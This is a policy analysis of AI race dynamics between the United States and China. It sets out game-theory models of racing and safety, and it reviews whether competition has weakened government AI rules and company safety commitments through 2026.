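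Even narrow talks on AI depend on the wider relationship between the two countries. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If it collapses, the trade officials who built the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.

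## Why do states race when they say they want safety?

A government can sincerely want AI to be safe and still speed up its development, because the danger depends partly on a rival it does not control. If it slows down alone, it may lose its lead while the rival builds the same dangerous system anyway. Heads of AI companies describe the same problem. When an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

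Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations for why states race when they say they want safety. Either each side would cheat even if it were sure its rival would keep its word, or each would keep its word if it were sure the other would too. The two explanations call for different remedies.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

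*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, presents a simple model of a race between two countries. Each country either develops AGI at a careful pace or accelerates by spending less on safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a probability x of being first, where x is less than one-half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

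Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one-quarter. Two careful countries each expect 6, halfway between 10 and 2. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 minus c, and its careful rival expects 4 minus c. If both accelerate, each expects 6 minus c. When c, the shared cost, is 1, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. In each cell below, the first number is the home country's payoff and the second is the rival's.

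| Shared cost of 1 | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Home country is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Home country accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5, although both could have had 6. Trust does not help, because a country that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by accelerating. Only changing the payoffs helps, so this game calls for enforcement. If a treaty imposed a penalty of 3 on any country that accelerated, accelerating would yield 4 against a careful rival and 2 against an accelerating one. Being careful would then be better in both cases, since it would still yield 6 and 3. But somebody has to be able to detect the acceleration and impose the penalty.

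With a shared cost of 3, the same race becomes a stag hunt, the game that Babic and Wong preferred as a comparison.

| Shared cost of 3 | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Home country is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Home country accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now each country does best by copying its rival. If both are careful, accelerating would lower a country's payoff from 6 to 5, and if both are accelerating, slowing down alone would lower it from 3 to 1. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice.

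In this game, a country should be careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. At exactly two-thirds, being careful and racing are each worth 4⅓ on average. If the shared cost were 10 instead of 3, a country would need to be only one-fifth sure. Countries that fear a catastrophe more therefore need less trust to cooperate.

Even in a stag hunt, a promise of restraint is weak evidence of what a country plans to do. A country that plans to accelerate still has a reason to promise restraint, because it wants its rival to be careful and gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival is. Inspections can help somebody punish a cheat in the prisoner's dilemma, while in the stag hunt they can reassure a country that already wants to keep its word.

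In this example, the game changes at a shared cost of 2, which is what a country gains by accelerating alone before it counts the danger. People who disagree about which game AI resembles therefore mostly disagree about how dangerous the race is compared with the prize. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the common argument that "we" must build AGI because otherwise "they" will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, because it would endanger the racers themselves. Abraham and colleagues leave the size of the danger open. Different parts of the competition may also be different games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in such games, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag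 hunt.

Countries also make such choices more than once. In a longer version of the RAND model, they choose a pace in every round until AGI arrives and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. A country that accelerates now can expect its rival to accelerate from then on. That threat can sustain restraint, even in a prisoner's dilemma, if careful development brings higher returns in the meantime and AGI probably won't arrive for many rounds. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to retaliate, so this kind of restraint is easiest while AGI seems distant and restraint seems least urgent.

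### How much safety do racers give up?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaces the choice between two paces with a sliding scale. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

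μ measures how much capability matters. Skipping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so recklessness can decide the race when μ is small, but the more capable team usually wins when μ is large. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe win. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it does not care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

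In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- **The gain.** Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing adds s·e. The expected gain is ε·s·e/μ.
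- **The cost.** With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

The teams are in equilibrium when the gain equals the cost, so s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(n·e)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. This is the result in the paper. Above that level a team gains by cutting safety, and below it a team gains by adding some.

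| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Safety level (s) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger in this example. Adding a third team raises the danger because each team is then less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. The model can show whether each factor raises or lowers the danger, but its probabilities are not forecasts, since nobody can measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1.

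### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes their race more dangerous. With two teams and μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

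A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If all the teams happen to be weak, the winner will be a team that cut corners.

When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose that the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up will not try to overtake, which is its lead divided by enmity, or 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth the same (0.4 × 0.5), so the runner-up gains nothing by trying. But the leader's AI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader could choose complete safety and the runner-up would still not try to overtake.

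Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to the first row, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Governments now know more because public benchmarks compare rival models soon after release, although companies keep their unreleased models mostly hidden. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that information can also lower the risk, because a state that learns it is far behind may give up.

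The result about information depends on the strong assumption that teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. A team that knows a rival's strength can work out how much safety it must give up to win, but it cannot use that knowledge to catch the rival breaking an agreement, because the model contains no agreements.

### When safety research fails to make a race safer

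*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which states have the option of waiting. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, at rates that depend partly on luck. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without risk. Losing the race is bad, but always less bad than a disaster.

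In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, so losing is 30 per cent as bad as a disaster, and one state is ahead. When each use of the most powerful version has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If engineers reduce that risk to 16 per cent, both states deploy their most powerful version at once. With the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 per cent to about 17 per cent.

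Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Further safety research does help once both states are deploying, but in this example engineers would have to cut the risk of each use to about 5 per cent just to bring the overall danger close to where it started. These figures describe the safest equilibrium for each level of risk, and real states might coordinate less well.

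The result depends on states knowing how large the danger is and holding back because of it. Bitter enemies may deploy the powerful version despite the danger, in which case safety research lowers the risk, as one would expect. The warning therefore applies most to moderate rivals and to small safety improvements to the most dangerous systems. It isn't an argument against safety research in general. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share safety results until they reduce the risk substantially, or could work on safer substitutes.

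They also found that a state slightly behind can be more dangerous than one level with its rival. A state far behind gives up, and a state that has drawn level can compete without taking the greatest risks. A state slightly behind can win only by deploying something it barely understands. If enmity is high, it may do so, and the leader may then take more risks to finish first. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a remedy in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer.

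An experiment gives some support to the point about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind, and also after their opponent had chosen it. Their position in the race mattered more than their general attitude to risk. But these analyses were exploratory, and the participants, unlike governments, did not have to consider generals, voters or intelligence reports.

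### Could self-interest lead to a pause?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is no worse for a state than the safe victory of a rival it thoroughly hates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (May 2026), allows a disaster to be far worse. They wanted to test the common objection that a moratorium on superintelligence is hopeless because every state gains by breaking it.

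In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Based on surveys of AI researchers, the model gives a racing winner a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so that winner's safety level, s, is 0.85. A winner that paused causes none. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C, so a C of 2 means that it is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The parameter σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is for a given lead.

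If its rival pauses, a state also prefers to pause when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × P − 1

where P is the state's chance of losing if both sides behave alike, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures the advantage that a state gets from racing while its rival pauses. Take two equal states, so that P is one-half, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. B is then 1.5, and racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The condition becomes C ≥ 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. A similar formula shows when a state would pause even while its rival raced, and gives a C of about 8.9.

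These two thresholds divide the possibilities for equal states into three:

- With C below about 1.6, both states race.
- With C between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt. A mutual pause is stable, but so is a mutual race.
- With C above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

A fourth case can arise when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved alike, and C is 2. The leader does best to pause, because it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid a catastrophe. Even then, the laggard does best to race despite the danger, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

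Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium need not be against a state's interests, but the result depends on how likely and how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. A government that put the risk of racing at 5 per cent instead of 15 would keep to a mutual pause only if C were at least about 2.9. The model also makes a pause attractive by assuming that pausing makes superintelligence completely safe and that one side still wins the prize afterwards. For the same thresholds to apply to a pause that only kept superintelligence from being built, both sides would have to value that pause just as much.

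Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the creation of safety institutes. This evidence is weaker for governments than for the public, since Britain and the United States have both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Two of the seven researchers, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, are at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Their affiliation is a reason to look closely at how the paper interprets the trend, though it does not affect the algebra.

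### Can rivals pace themselves without an enforcer?

In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Later that month Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government to make them. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

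Each company chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits is possible only when the leading company's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α larger than β.

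Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge. If both companies pace, each gives up some growth from its own progress but also suffers less from its rival's, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). A company that paces while its rival races gives up its own growth without that benefit, so it loses (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two losses with the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is.

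With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the costs are 0.5 and 1:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing; permanent pacing cannot last |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above 1 | Pacing; racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

The middle row is another stag hunt, because both companies would rather pace together but neither wants to pace alone. In the last row, the danger is great enough that a company can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

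Faster safety research helps. If g rises from one-half to three-quarters, the two cut-offs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so companies will pace at lower levels of danger. Stafford and colleagues reached a more worrying result because in their model a safety improvement makes a reckless option less frightening. In this model, it also lets careful companies move faster, so they give up less by staying safe.

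Transparency usually helps too, unlike in the Armstrong model. If companies can hide new models for a fixed time before deploying them, a company that secretly stops pacing can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. Where both outcomes are possible, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, companies can tolerate a delay about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

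The two models lead to different conclusions about information because they concern different kinds of it. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are but can then only finish the race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether a rival has abandoned cooperation and can respond. But more transparency is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a company that stops can never restart, Fudenberg and Koh found that faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

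This case for voluntary pacing depends mainly on the race having no finish line. Profits rise gradually, and a company that falls slightly behind can race again, so the threat of retaliation matters. A country whose rival had gained a decisive strategic advantage might never get a chance to retaliate, so anyone who expects superintelligence to bring such an advantage has much less reason to find the model reassuring. The model also assumes that safety knowledge improves at the same speed whatever the companies do, although racing companies may move researchers away from safety.

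### What the models leave out

All these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race between the United States and China, and lists among its limitations that private actors and smaller states may be players too. The number of players matters, as the Armstrong formula shows, and so does who they are. Much of the race to AGI is between American companies, and the US government could impose the same rules on all of them. It has no such power over Chinese companies. Treating "the United States" as one player hides this difference, and makes a problem that legislation could partly solve look like one that needs a treaty.

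Companies also influence what their government wants. Chip companies gain from exports and model developers gain from light regulation, whatever the effect on national security. The "prize" in a payoff table may therefore be a gain for an influential industry rather than for the whole country.

Domestic politics also changes the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party also competes to stay in power, and that an American president faces an election every four years. A leader can take credit for an AI boom now, while a catastrophe may happen under a successor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, impatience favours racing, so short terms of office would push governments to race. A government may also race for reasons that have little to do with its rival. The American rule on rented chips, for example, was partly a response to a scandal at Nvidia.

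Most of these models assume that competitors know the payoffs, so misperception may be their most important omission. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. The race for the atomic bomb is the classic example. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945, as Stafford and colleagues recount. Fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for accepting such risks, but Germany was far from having one and had surrendered two months before the test.

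The RAND example shows how misperception alone can start a race. Suppose both countries put the shared cost of acceleration at 3, so each would be careful if the other were. But each wrongly believes that its rival puts the cost at only 1 and will accelerate whatever happens. Each country then accelerates to avoid being left with a payoff of 1, and both end up with 3 instead of 6. They could avoid this race without any penalties if they could convince each other that they take the danger seriously. If one of them really does put the cost at 1, better communication will only confirm the other's fear that it will accelerate.

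## Does competition weaken regulation?

The models in the previous section predict that rivals will give up some safety to get ahead. Since 2025, governments and companies have loosened a number of AI rules, and many of them cited competitors as a reason. But a politician who already dislikes a rule also has an incentive to cite competition with China when removing it. On the evidence up to December 2026, competition has weakened companies' voluntary promises more than it has weakened government rules. Governments have often used competition as an argument against AI rules, but it is rarely the best explanation of what then happened to those rules.

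### What would count as evidence

A case is strong evidence that competition weakens regulation if decision-makers dropped, delayed or diluted a rule and cited a rival, and no other cause explains their decision equally well. Other common causes are lobbying, ideology and the cost of compliance.

Ruling out other causes is the hardest part, but comparisons help. If two governments face the same rival and only one drops the rule, the rival cannot be the whole explanation. Competition is also a less likely cause if the decision-makers wanted the rule gone before they mentioned a rival, or if the rule could not have slowed the race. A limit on training frontier models could slow it, but a law about tenant-screening software would hardly affect the balance with China.

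### Biden's executive order

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about the training and share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, a few hours after taking office.

The evidence that Trump repealed the order because of a rival is weaker. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) points out that he dismissed AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership". It calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up AI oversight to win the race. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, where it complained that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Biden also saw China as a rival, and he restricted its access to chips while keeping the reporting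 duty. That the two presidents made opposite choices suggests that party and ideology mattered more. The duty also took developers little time, since the largest ones were already running such tests.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so American states have written many of the country's AI rules. Opponents of those rules have therefore turned to pre-emption, in which national law overrides state or regional law.

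In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Abiri recounts that supporters warned the United States would lose the AI arms race to China without this moratorium. The moratorium would have covered "automated decision systems" as well as AI models, so it would have blocked rules on software for screening tenants or job applicants. A government worried only about frontier models would not have needed such a broad ban. Companies that wanted to avoid 50 different sets of rules had more to gain from it.

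The argument about China also failed to persuade the Senate, which removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor there, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Even so, some of the strongest critics of China opposed the moratorium, including Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed cutting off nearly all American cooperation with China on AI. Seventeen Republican governors also asked the Senate to drop it. Hawley and the governors cared about protecting children and consumers, and about their states' right to make laws.

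Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he described a race with adversaries that American companies could win only if they were free of burdensome regulation. His other reasons included the difficulty of complying with many different state laws and his view that some of them forced ideological bias into AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), he told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme's funding.

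A president cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued against the order and each later attempt, according to Broadband Breakfast. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law. Neither proposal is a statute, and no court had endorsed the commission's theory by the end of November.

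Pressure can weaken a law without a court ruling, however. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of high-risk AI to take care that it did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

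Colorado is the best American example of a state weakening a law after the federal government invoked the AI race, but it is poor evidence that competition was the cause. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations about the burden on business when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025, before Trump's order. The law also dealt with discrimination, and requiring an American bank to check its lending software for bias does not help a Chinese laboratory.

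### Pre-emption with something in return

Pre-emption weakens regulation only if the national rule is weaker than the state rules it replaces. Lawyers call a national rule a ceiling if it stops states from going further, and a floor if it sets a minimum that states can add to.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In exchange, auditors would have examined OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). No federal law now requires such audits, so the draft could have tightened the rules for those four companies while preventing states from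 writing better ones. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The same two lawmakers' FRONTIER Act is narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws. On 19 November, Trahan called for making the bill a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would remain in force.

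The November midterm elections make a ceiling less likely. Democrats are due to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026) says this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, although Trump can still veto bills. China will be as strong a competitor in January as it was in November, so a change in American policy would be further evidence that party control matters more than competition with China.

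### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, marks exams or works as a safety component in a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. For uses such as hiring and education, the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect six days before that date.

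| High-risk systems | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring, education and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay will last longer for some systems. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the new date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years.

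In the law's preamble, the European Union attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up authorities, which made compliance more expensive than expected. None of the preamble's 47 paragraphs mentions the United States, China or a race. The standards were indeed late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard appeared only in October 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to meet legal duties with little detailed guidance.

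Missing standards do not fully explain the changes. The Commission had proposed starting the duties six or 12 months after the standards and other tools were ready, and no later than the new dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but the duties will now stay on hold even if the standards arrive early. Legislators also simplified registration and extended lighter paperwork to more companies, and neither change depends on standards.

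Competition better explains those changes. MacCarthy and Propp (2025), in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, write that the Commission "dramatically changed course" to keep Europe from falling behind in the AI race. They trace this to a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, about Europe's failure to build an innovative technology industry. The European Economic and Social Committee's *Digital Omnibus* also describes the aim as boosting competitiveness and making AI easier to develop in Europe.

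Others point to pressure from Washington. Chambers' *What is the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package* lists lost investment and trade relations with the Trump administration, which was willing to impose tariffs, as major reasons for the review. MacCarthy and Propp doubt that this pressure mattered much. The Commission did not change the two laws the US government most disliked, on digital markets and online platforms. Within weeks of its proposal, it also fined X, Musk's social network, €120 million and opened investigations into Meta and Google.

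Europe's case therefore supports the modest claim that fear of economic decline, along with an administrative failure, helped to delay and weaken some duties. But the EU was mostly worried about losing business to American companies, which is not an AI arms race as defined here.

The weakening is also limited. Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says Brussels only bought time. An online guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, says that legislators rolled back nothing that was already in force. That is nearly right, but they did loosen a duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they need only take measures to support this.

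The same law also makes some rules stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The Commission's AI Office gained more direct power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models. (The Commission also proposed changes to data protection law, which a later section covers.)

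### From safety to security

When Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, they also changed the institutes' tasks. The British government said its institute would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US government told its institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to assess adversaries' AI systems and help resist foreign rules that burden American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

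The institutes never had binding powers, so neither government weakened a rule by doing this, but both changed which harms they look for. A government in a race still wants to know whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons, because an enemy might use it. It has less use for research into whether a model treats job applicants fairly. Rivalry may have helped to push such research aside, but the Trump administration also objected to work on bias for ideological reasons. In Britain, the wish to attract American investment is another plausible cause.

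### Company promises

Companies give the clearest evidence, because several of them named competition as a reason when they changed their own policies.

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. In the announcement, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead in AI. This is an arms-race argument, but Google also had money at stake, and it received one of the Pentagon's AI contracts five months later.

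OpenAI added an escape clause to its safety framework in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own protections stronger than its rival's. The clause lets one developer's weaker safeguards justify weaker safeguards at another, which is close to a race to the bottom, although OpenAI's conditions would slow the process.

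Anthropic went further in February 2026. In its original 2023 policy, it had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It replaced this with a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's other reasons included the difficulty of measuring whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and the lack of government action.

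In all three cases, a company cited competitors when it weakened a promise or gave itself permission to weaken one. Competition still matters if the company had other motives, such as profit, because a cautious company can lose customers to its rivals. But the competitors that matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic are other American laboratories, so these changes are weak evidence about rivalry between states. Companies also still hold back at times. Two months after it changed its policy, Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos to the public.

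Safety grades are weaker evidence about the effect of competition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists competitive pressure among the factors that make every AI risk worse. It reproduces the Future of Life Institute's grades for how well seven companies had prepared for extreme risks from future AI. The highest grade was a D, and five companies, including Chinese and American ones, got an F. But the grades come from a single summer, so they cannot show whether competition had made the companies less prepared.

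Companies also carry the argument from business into politics. When the White House asked for ideas for its action plan in 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of the global competition. Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. This is a plausible account of why the argument is so common. It also means that much of what looks like the effect of rivalry may be the effect of lobbying. (Abiri's main argument, that deregulation does not even deliver security, belongs to a later section.)

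### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

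For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

| Five-year judgement of competitive dynamics | Result |
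|---|---|
| Average severity if nothing changes | 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks |
| Chance of catastrophic harm if nothing changes | 16.6% (95% interval: 12.0% to 21.6%) |
| Chance of catastrophic harm with pragmatic, cost-effective measures | 7% |

The fall from 16.6 to 7 per cent is among the largest in the study. It may mean the experts consider racing unusually easy to reduce, but Saeri and colleagues warn that a high starting figure also has more room to fall. They also left "pragmatic measures" vague, so the experts may have had different policies in mind.

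There are other reasons to treat the figures with caution. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part, and 79 per cent of the sample came from Europe or North America. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and when all of them chose their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular answers.

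The experts estimated how much harm racing might do, but did not judge whether it had weakened any particular rule. Saeri and colleagues argue that competition tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules or to offer self-regulation in their place. They conclude that competition could weaken both developers and regulators, the groups the experts consider most responsible for safety, at the same time. The study makes that a reasonable concern but does not test it.

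### Rules that governments made anyway

China's rules on generative AI suggest that competition does not reliably prevent regulation. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and content. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

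Beijing softened these rules before adopting them. The April 2023 draft would have required companies to ensure that generated content was true and accurate. The final version requires them to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempts research systems that the public cannot use. Chinese officials wanted a strong AI industry, so competition probably played some part. But they kept the controls that mattered most to the Communist Party, including the requirement that content uphold "core socialist values". China's example undermines the claim that a country must leave AI unregulated to compete, although many of its rules protect the government's control over information more than they protect users.

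California and New York regulated frontier AI developers while the federal government was trying to stop states from doing so. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers safety frameworks and requires large developers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Starting in January 2027, the act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

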